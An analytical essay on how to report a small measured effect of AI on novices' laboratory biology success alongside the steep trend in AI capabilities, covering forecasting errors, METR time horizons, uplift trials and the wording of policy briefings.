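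In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reached the same conclusion about both thresholds "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also placed that model between the two thresholds.

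Anthropic's most recent decision was that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, falls short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He quotes an exercise in which expert teams used the model, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken the teams 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made frequent errors of judgement. Mowshowitz doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

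These judgements are consistent with the laboratory trial. When Anthropic places a model above CB-1, it is deciding that the risk is high enough to require stronger safeguards, and it can reasonably decide that without proof that novices succeed in a laboratory. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, a stricter safety designation in 2025 partly because the company's own small trials had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Planning, like answering questions, doesn't require anyone to do the laboratory work.

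What a model can do is also a separate question from what the public can do with it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is publicly available with strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Such safeguards have not always been much of an obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used models from 2025, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

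OpenAI has also added new biology tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of them, including one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out by itself. The tests Turner describes examine the model working alone, so they give little direct evidence about whether it helps novices.

A new trial would be better evidence on that question. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the researchers behind the 2025 trial, recommends running trials every six months, ideally. On that schedule, two more would have ended by August 2026. The researcher also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. Participants in the 2025 trial had a working laboratory and were paid to attend, which few novices could count on elsewhere, but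 they had only eight weeks and could not ask another person for help.

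## Do people underestimate AI progress?

AI models have repeatedly reached particular test scores sooner than forecasters predicted. Forecasters have also overestimated what people would achieve with AI's help. It is much less clear whether exponential growth bias caused either mistake, because most forecasts of AI progress don't start from an agreed growth rate.

### Experiments on growth bias and AI

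Meikle and Bonner (2024), in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, tested the idea directly, in two experiments with several hundred people in the United States. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, they concluded that the bias leads people to underestimate AI. They also found that people reject unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. One question asked participants to imagine that AI equals human intelligence in 20 years, and to say how positive they felt about that future. (To illustrate the bias, the news item values a penny doubled 64 times at "more than 184 billion dollars". The true figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.)

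Meikle had developed the argument in his doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), which reports six studies of American online workers. In one, 802 people chose how many times more intelligent humans were than computers, or computers than humans, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then told them what their answers implied for 50 years later. For example, if someone thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and computers improved by 50% a year, computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

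People agreed slightly less with the result when it was about humans (4.29 on a seven-point scale) than when it was about chimpanzees (4.54). Among those who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees. Meikle attributes the difference to wishful thinking, since people don't want computers to surpass them. But even without wishful thinking, it is easier to believe that computers will surpass chimpanzees than humans. Bad arithmetic can't explain why people doubted the result either, because Meikle had done the arithmetic for them. Someone who saw a figure like 600,000 could reasonably doubt that 50% growth would last for 50 years, or that multiples of intelligence mean anything.

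The dissertation's evidence on growth bias is indirect. In one study, 455 people estimated what $1 would become at various growth rates. At 50% a year, 98% of them guessed too low for year 20, and all of them did for year 40. In another, Meikle asked 213 people in September 2017 when computers would manage 12 tasks. The median answers for four tasks that computers had already done were all in the future. For example, the median for beating a professional poker player was 2020, although an AI had beaten four professionals earlier that year. These people didn't know what AI could already do, a mistake they could make without misjudging compounding. Meikle asked neither group to project AI capabilities from a known growth rate.

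In one comparison, the public expected AI to advance sooner than experts did, contrary to Meikle's prediction. He asked 388 people when there would be a 50% chance that AI could do most jobs as well as a typical human, or that it could pass an hour-long Turing test by convincing a judge in a written conversation that it was human. Their median answers were 2040 for jobs and 2030 for the Turing test, while AI experts in earlier surveys had said about 2045 and 2040. However, the experts had answered years before and had seen less progress.

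The dissertation's studies all predate ChatGPT, and nobody can yet check answers about how intelligent computers will be decades from now. The studies are therefore weak evidence about whether people misjudge the models of 2026, whose performance researchers can measure.

### How forecasters have done

Predictions of test scores are better evidence because the results are known. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two forecasting contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. In 2021, professional forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Forecasters' predictions were too low again in the contest for 2023, and AI experts' predictions were even lower.

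The Forecasting Research Institute found the same error in a larger tournament, which it ran between June and October 2022 with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate on these questions overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

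Biology experts have made similar errors about AI in their own field. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached that standard by April 2025, within months of the survey.

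Another example is AI's progress at forecasting. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasted two guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, the company that selects superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute is comparing new models with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. This is a good reason to doubt exact parity, but Cowen's guess still looks much closer than Silver's.

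### A forecast made with the trend in view

None of this shows what happens when a forecaster knows the growth rate and takes it seriously, as Cotra, the METR researcher, did. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the longest time horizon that any AI model would have on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours.

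In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide confidence interval. Of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

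Twelve hours was still below her median, so the forecast had not yet failed. But just one more doubling in ten months would bring the horizon to 24 hours. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 80 hours by December, twice her 80th percentile.

Cotra compounded correctly, but her median was too low because she assumed too slow a growth rate. A five-hour horizon grows to 18 hours in 13 months if it doubles every 7 months, as it had since 2019. She forecast more than that because growth might have sped up. At METR's January estimate of a doubling every 4.3 months, the horizon would grow to 41 hours.

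Choosing too low a rate is a different error from exponential growth bias. According to *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations* (2024), one possible cause is that people allow too little for unexpected events that speed a trend up, compared with events that slow it down. Cotra describes how the trend in AI time horizons could speed up. A month-long software project is easier to divide among several workers than a one-hour task, so AI models that can reliably do week-long pieces might soon manage much longer projects by working together.

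### What people expect by 2030

There is also little survey evidence that the public expects slower progress than experts do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

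| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The public gave rapid progress slightly more weight than economists or superforecasters did. If trouble with compounding were lowering the public's expectations, the public would probably have given it less weight than the experts did, unless the experts had the same trouble.

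The choice of scenarios limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. People who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow" because there was no lower option, so the survey can't separate them from people who expected steady improvement. On software, the slow scenario may also have been close to the present. By the time the survey ended, METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon, although its tasks are tidier than most freelance work. Participants also had to judge which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so their answers partly reflect what they thought of the panel.

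Expecting capable AI didn't lead people to expect an economic boom. The median forecast for annual US economic growth over the five years to 2030 was between 2.4% and 2.5% in every group. The median economist expected only 3.3% even if AI progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive. A low forecast of AI's economic impact is therefore not evidence that someone underestimates its capabilities.

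### When forecasters expected too much

The same kinds of experts who underestimated AI's score on the virology test overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory. Before the results of the 2025 biology trial were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many participants would complete its three central tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report their median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

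| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | With AI divided by without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' forecasts were closest to the actual success rates, and virologists' were furthest away. But the virologists' median forecasts implied the smallest relative benefit from AI, so they look better when judged on how much AI helps. There were only 17 virologists, so neither comparison is precise.

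The trial is stronger evidence against the predicted success rate than against the predicted benefit. Four of 77 people succeeded, which would be unlikely if the true success rate with AI were 27%. The expected gain didn't appear either, but the trial couldn't rule out the ratio of 2.3 implied by the forecasters' medians.

The overestimate also may not be specific to AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments. People may expect too much of any intervention that researchers consider worth testing.

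After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters predicted what would happen if researchers repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. That is growth of about 12% a year, far slower than the growth in time horizons. The forecasters may have underestimated progress, or they may have reasonably judged that better models won't remove the practical difficulties of laboratory work. A new trial would help settle this.

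Self-driving cars are another case in which practical change came more slowly than an expert expected. Meikle's dissertation recounts asking Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell said probably not until 2025 or 2030 and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. In a pilot study, 100 online workers gave a median answer of 2055. Meikle presented the gap as a sign that the public would be surprised. However, people still drive the great majority of those miles in 2026, and the public's date now looks more realistic.

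### How to tell the explanations apart

A low forecast can come from misjudged compounding, reasonable doubt that a trend will last, or wishful thinking. Suppose three people know that the best AI model has a 5-hour time horizon and that horizons have been doubling every 4 months. Continued doubling would give 40 hours in a year, but each person predicts 20, possibly for a different one of these reasons.

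Only the accountant has exponential growth bias, because the accountant expects the trend to continue but adds 5 hours every 4 months instead of doubling. The engineer thinks progress will slow to a doubling every 6 months, which gives 20 hours after a year. The translator says 20 because the model might replace translators, but would have said 40 if it were going to help with translations.

Asking all three for the doubling time they expect would reveal the accountant's error, because a doubling time of 4 months is inconsistent with the accountant's prediction of 20 hours. Showing them the calculation should also change the accountant's prediction but not the engineer's. The translator's wishful thinking is harder to detect, because people can justify a hopeful prediction by choosing a longer doubling time. To detect it, a researcher would have to give randomly chosen groups the same facts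 about AI progress but different accounts of whether the outcome would be good for them.

Meikle tried something similar with 909 people. Half read that computers would help with a growing number of jobs, and half read that computers would replace workers. They then rated their agreement with a prediction that this would extend to essentially all jobs, bringing either prosperity or poverty. Agreement averaged 4.09 out of 7 for the prosperity prediction and 3.48 for the poverty prediction. But someone could believe that AI will be able to do every job and still doubt that poverty will follow, so the lower rating doesn't necessarily mean people expected less of AI. The gap was not significantly larger when growth was faster, so there was no clear sign that wishful thinking makes growth bias worse.

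Wishful thinking doesn't explain the biology forecasts well either. Biosecurity experts presumably didn't want novices with AI to succeed at tasks that model the production of a virus, yet they overestimated how many would.

People can be wrong to doubt a trend without being biased. The simplest forecast by Ge and colleagues put the ceiling on time horizons far too low because of the curve they chose, not because of careless arithmetic.

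People can also misjudge what AI can do today. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) argues that people judge AI by what is hard for humans. Someone who sees a model fail at an easy puzzle may assume that it can't do advanced mathematics. A forecast that starts from too low a level will be too low even if the forecaster gets the growth rate and the compounding right.

"Exponential growth bias" is therefore the wrong term for most of the surprise at AI progress. Scores on tests such as MATH can't exceed 100%, so they can't keep growing exponentially, and a forecaster who underestimates them may not have misjudged compounding. Time horizons have grown exponentially so far, but Cotra's forecast was low because of the growth rate she assumed. The term applies when someone accepts a growth rate and then gives a figure lower than that rate implies. Otherwise, it is more accurate to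 say that the person underestimated AI progress and leave the cause open until someone tests it.

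## How can a small measured effect and a steep trend be reported together?

An accurate report states the trial's result and the rate of AI progress separately. It dates the AI models that people used in the trial and names the kind of task the rate refers to. It doesn't combine the two into one number, because nobody has measured how improvements in AI models change what novices achieve in a laboratory. Readers who see only the trial's result may assume it still holds for newer models, and those who see only the rate of progress may treat it as a forecast of harm.

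### Treating an old result as a lasting fact

Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in the title of their paper on the biology trial, and their abstract limits the conclusion to models from that time. Summaries can easily omit the date. For example, "AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory" extends a finding about a few models to AI in general and treats "no significant difference" as "no difference".

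The result had begun to go out of date before the paper was published. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days later. If the time horizon of the best models doubled every 131 days, as METR estimated for models released since 2023, it grew 2.6-fold in that time.

The AI developer Reflection made a similar mistake in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). The report describes a trial with 20 participants that compared an early version of the company's Beam model with another model, Kimi K3, on a planning task with no laboratory work. Reflection says that one outlier and the small sample make the estimates uncertain, but still concludes that neither model "offers material bio uplift" to novices. The sample is too small and noisy to support that conclusion. Comparing the two models also can't show whether either helps more than the internet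 alone. Reflection is preparing laboratory trials for more capable models, which could provide better evidence.

### Treating a capability curve as a forecast of harm

From the end of the trial to early December 2026 is about 15.5 months. If the doubling time is m months, the length of software tasks that AI models can complete grows over that period by a factor of

2^(15.5/m)

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Doublings | Growth in task length |
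|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 2.2 | about 5 times |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023 | 3.6 | about 12 times |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 4.3 | about 20 times |

These factors are rough. METR's confidence interval for the middle estimate gives a range of 8 to 21 times. The starting date also matters, because most of the models in the trial were already available when it began. Counting from 26 June 2025 gives about 6, 16 and 28 times.

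The growth factor is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

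Multiplying these factors by 1.4, the trial's pooled estimate of uplift, does not give a valid estimate of current uplift. If models are now 12 times better, the result would be an uplift of about 17-fold. But 6.6% of the internet group completed the three central tasks, so a 17-fold uplift would mean a success rate of 112%, which is impossible.

One problem is that task length and success rate don't grow in proportion, even in software. Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon, meaning it completes half of all one-hour tasks, and β in METR's formula is 0.6. A newer model with the same β and a 12-hour horizon would complete about 90% of one-hour tasks, so making the horizon 12 times longer would less than double the success rate on those tasks.

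The trend also comes from a different field. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. Laboratory work is one such task, since a novice may wait days to learn that a step has failed.

### When better models don't change the outcome

A better model doesn't always change the outcome of people's work, even in programming. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers and compared them with people who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed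 code changes that were merged (added to the project) within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

Hua also studied developers who upgraded to newer models. Across five upgrades, the share of changes merged moved by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to 0.2). But these developers were already getting about 95% of their changes merged, so no model could have raised the share by more than about 5 points. Merging is also a weak test of quality, because in a sample from the first analysis, 95% of merges were done by the developer who wrote the change.

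The number of merged changes per week has no such ceiling. It rose by 2.4% compared with developers who didn't upgrade (interval −4.9% to 10.2%). Developers may have used the better model for harder changes, and a count doesn't measure their difficulty. Still, anyone who projected output from benchmark scores would probably have expected a larger increase.

Uplift in a laboratory could stay flat for years and then jump. Suppose a project requires ten correct decisions, a novice follows the AI's advice on all of them, and one in five novices who get all ten right can then do the practical work.

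| AI is right on each decision | All ten are right | Novice completes the project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 7% |
| 99% | 90% | 18% |

In a group of 77 people, the improvement from 50% to 70% would probably produce no successes. An equal improvement from 70% to 90% would raise the expected number of successes from less than one to about five. In this example, even perfect advice could raise the success rate no higher than 20%, because of the practical work. The example is simplified, since real decisions aren't independent and novices can find some answers online. But it shows why two trials in a row might find nothing and a third might find a large effect, without any sudden change in the models. It is also consistent with the finding by Rodriguez and colleagues that wrong advice held back many of the 2025 participants.

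According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people working alone gain mainly information and troubleshooting help from AI, and their lack of practical skill still limits them. Organised groups can pool their skills and make more use of the same information, so a trial with individual novices can't show how much a group would gain.

### How to measure a trend in uplift

To find a trend in uplift, researchers have to repeat the same task with successive models and similar participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists many existing biology studies (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A randomised 2024 study with 15 teams found no significant uplift, a 2024 OpenAI study with 100 people found at most a mild effect, and the 2026 study of computer-based tasks found 4.16-fold uplift.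 Each study used different tasks, participants and measures, so these results don't establish a trend, even though they look like a steep rise in date order. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against comparing such estimates directly because of these differences.

One trial on the list tested two models, and uplift was 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released these models together, so the result compares a stronger model with a weaker one and can't show change over time.

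METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Fable 5, released in June. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning, or further training, an existing AI model. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

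The pilot measures progress in hours of human work on one task, a unit that means the same thing for both models. It also suits the question better than a benchmark does, because people did the work. But a single programming task can't represent research in general, and the result of this one is unusually easy to check because a computer can time the program. Both groups had AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much faster they were than people without it. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

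The two models came out about four months apart, so the 1.8-fold speed-up looks close to the rate implied by METR's doubling time for software tasks. That may be a coincidence, because two models give only one ratio and many different curves can pass through two points. Repeating the task with a third and fourth model would begin to show whether the speed-up was typical.

Such repetition is affordable for software. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes giving people 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI, and repeating them whenever a new model comes out. It estimates the cost at roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much for specialised work.

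Biology trials are much harder to repeat. The 2025 trial scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for 153 people, or almost 24,000 hours of participants' time. A repeat of the same size could also be inconclusive if success remained rare. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. They would also need a new internet-only group each time, because online resources change too. A shorter task that more novices can finish would be easier to repeat, although it would provide less evidence about how they would do on a whole project.

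### Three versions of a briefing

Suppose an adviser has one paragraph in December 2026 to tell a minister how much AI helps novices in biology. The first version gives only the level:

> In the largest laboratory trial to date, novices with AI did no better than novices with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the main tasks, compared with 7% of those without.

The percentages are correct, but the minister can't tell that the models were well over a year old or that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The second version gives only the trend:

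> AI capabilities are doubling about every four months. At that pace, models will be seven times as capable in a year, so the risk of biological misuse is growing rapidly.

The doubling was in the length of software tasks, and "seven times as capable" has no clear meaning. News reports also equate task length with capability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The word "so" in the draft also makes a guess about biology look like a consequence of the software trend.

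The third version gives both:

> Between June and August 2025, researchers tested whether the leading AI models of the time helped novices with laboratory biology. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The trial was small, so the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it. AI models have improved since then. The length of software tasks they can complete has been doubling about every four months, but this does not measure how much they help with laboratory work, and no similar trial of newer models appears to have reported results. Developers should keep their current biology safeguards for now. If a larger trial finds that AI at least doubles novices' success rate, the government should require stronger safeguards. If it rules out a doubling, the government should review whether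 the current ones are still necessary.

The recommendations are examples, and a minister might reasonably choose a different threshold, but the adviser should name one before the next result arrives. If there is room for only two sentences, the adviser could write: "In a small trial in mid-2025, novices with AI did about as well in the laboratory as those with only the internet. Models have improved quickly since, but we don't know whether they now help novices more."

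### How well the evidence supports this wording

The doubling time is the best-supported choice in the third version. The same growth could be stated as about 17% a month, but Schonger and Sele's students made larger errors when they saw growth rates instead of doubling times. Applying their result here is an extrapolation, because the students were projecting the number of cases in an epidemic. A minister has to judge what a software trend implies for biology, and no wording of the growth rate can settle that.

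The sentence about what the trend does not measure rests on a looser analogy with climate change. Many people assume that CO2 in the air follows the same pattern as emissions, and they do better when a question makes them compare emissions with uptake. Readers may likewise assume that biological uplift follows the software trend unless the writer says otherwise, though nobody appears to have tested this.

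Giving a range also has some experimental support. In Banerjee and Majumdar's experiment, people who saw a range no longer underestimated growth in COVID-19 cases. That range was for the next case count, though, and people may not read a range for the effect of AI the same way. The draft avoids words such as "startling" because a lesson on compound interest that stressed astonishing growth raised people's valuations without making them more accurate. That finding comes from household finance.

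The dates and the closing conditions aren't based on an experiment. They address problems in the 2020 briefing, when the available growth estimates described the previous few weeks and officials didn't say which case numbers would show that the doubling time had changed.

Another choice is whether to report successes or failures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends telling government decision-makers that a risk has a 10% chance of happening instead of a 90% chance of not happening, because the positive version may encourage risk-taking. It cites medical research in which patients were more willing to accept a treatment when told the chance of having no side effects. This would be a poor rule for a neutral briefing, since the wording would be chosen to influence the decision. "Four of the 77" is better because it shows that 4 succeeded and 73 didn't.

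No published experiment appears to have tested any of this wording on policymakers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023 but did not vary how it presented the facts. About a fifth answered "I don't know" to questions about AI's effects on local inequality and on the national economy, so many officials may not have firm opinions that a briefing would need to change. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested ways of presenting AI policy risks by comparing personalised stories that participants wrote with an AI against ready-made ones. However, the participants were members of the public recruited online, and the experiments did not compare levels with trends.

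### How published reports word it

In early 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, written by experts for governments, described an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden advance. The report also describes policies that require specific safeguards once new evidence of a risk appears. The last two sentences of the third draft set out a policy of this kind.

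The report's leaders later discussed an interim update in a Transformer article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote that several AI companies had added safeguards to their 2025 models because the companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models posed biological risks. This wording is more accurate than Reflection's because it doesn't present missing evidence as evidence of safety.

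The 2026 abstract by Hong and colleagues is a good example of balanced wording. They date the models, report the null result next to the possible modest benefit, and call for more laboratory tests as models improve. They give no rate of progress, which is reasonable since nobody has measured one for laboratory uplift. Anthropic's 2026 system cards state which risk threshold a model has reached and how uncertain the company is, but readers can't tell from them how quickly models are approaching the next threshold.

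METR's November update shows how to describe a trend that has no natural unit. Newsroom America reports that the best models' attempts at designing AI evaluations went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. This comparison gives a direction and a period, but not a doubling time. Biosecurity experts could use similar labels to rate how much successive models help novices.

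### Is reporting the trend a form of advocacy?

A critic could object that mentioning the trend makes a null result sound urgent and pushes the reader towards regulation. If growth then slows, officials may trust the next warning less. Vallance faced similar criticism in 2020. The trend may also be less reliable than it looks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark has become a leading indicator of AI progress but isn't designed well enough for that role.

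The objection is strong against the second draft, which forecasts another year of growth and draws a conclusion about harm. It is weaker against the third, which says only that task lengths have been doubling. That would still be true if progress stopped now, although METR could revise the estimate. The experiments on explaining growth did not follow people until a projection failed, so we don't know how much trust officials lose when a trend slows.

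Leaving out the trend also implies a forecast. A minister who reads only the 2025 result while deciding on rules for 2027 will probably assume that it will still hold then, and is less likely to question this assumption because nobody has stated it.

A writer can slant either the effect or the trend by choosing among correct numbers. METR's doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 implies that the software tasks AI can complete have become about 39 times longer since the trial ended, while the seven-month doubling time implies 5 times. For uplift, a writer could choose 0.8 from the trial's main outcome, 1.4 from its pooled analysis or 4.16 from the computer-based study. The best protection is to choose the measure and the period before seeing which gives the most striking number, and to mention the alternatives if they would change the advice.

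The software trend doesn't measure help in a laboratory, so it may not belong in a briefing on biology. The adviser could replace it with the finding by Rodriguez and colleagues that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled novices in the trial. That finding gives no rate and covers only part of the work, but it is much closer to what the minister needs to know. The main reason to include the software trend is to explain why a result from 2025 needs rechecking so soon.
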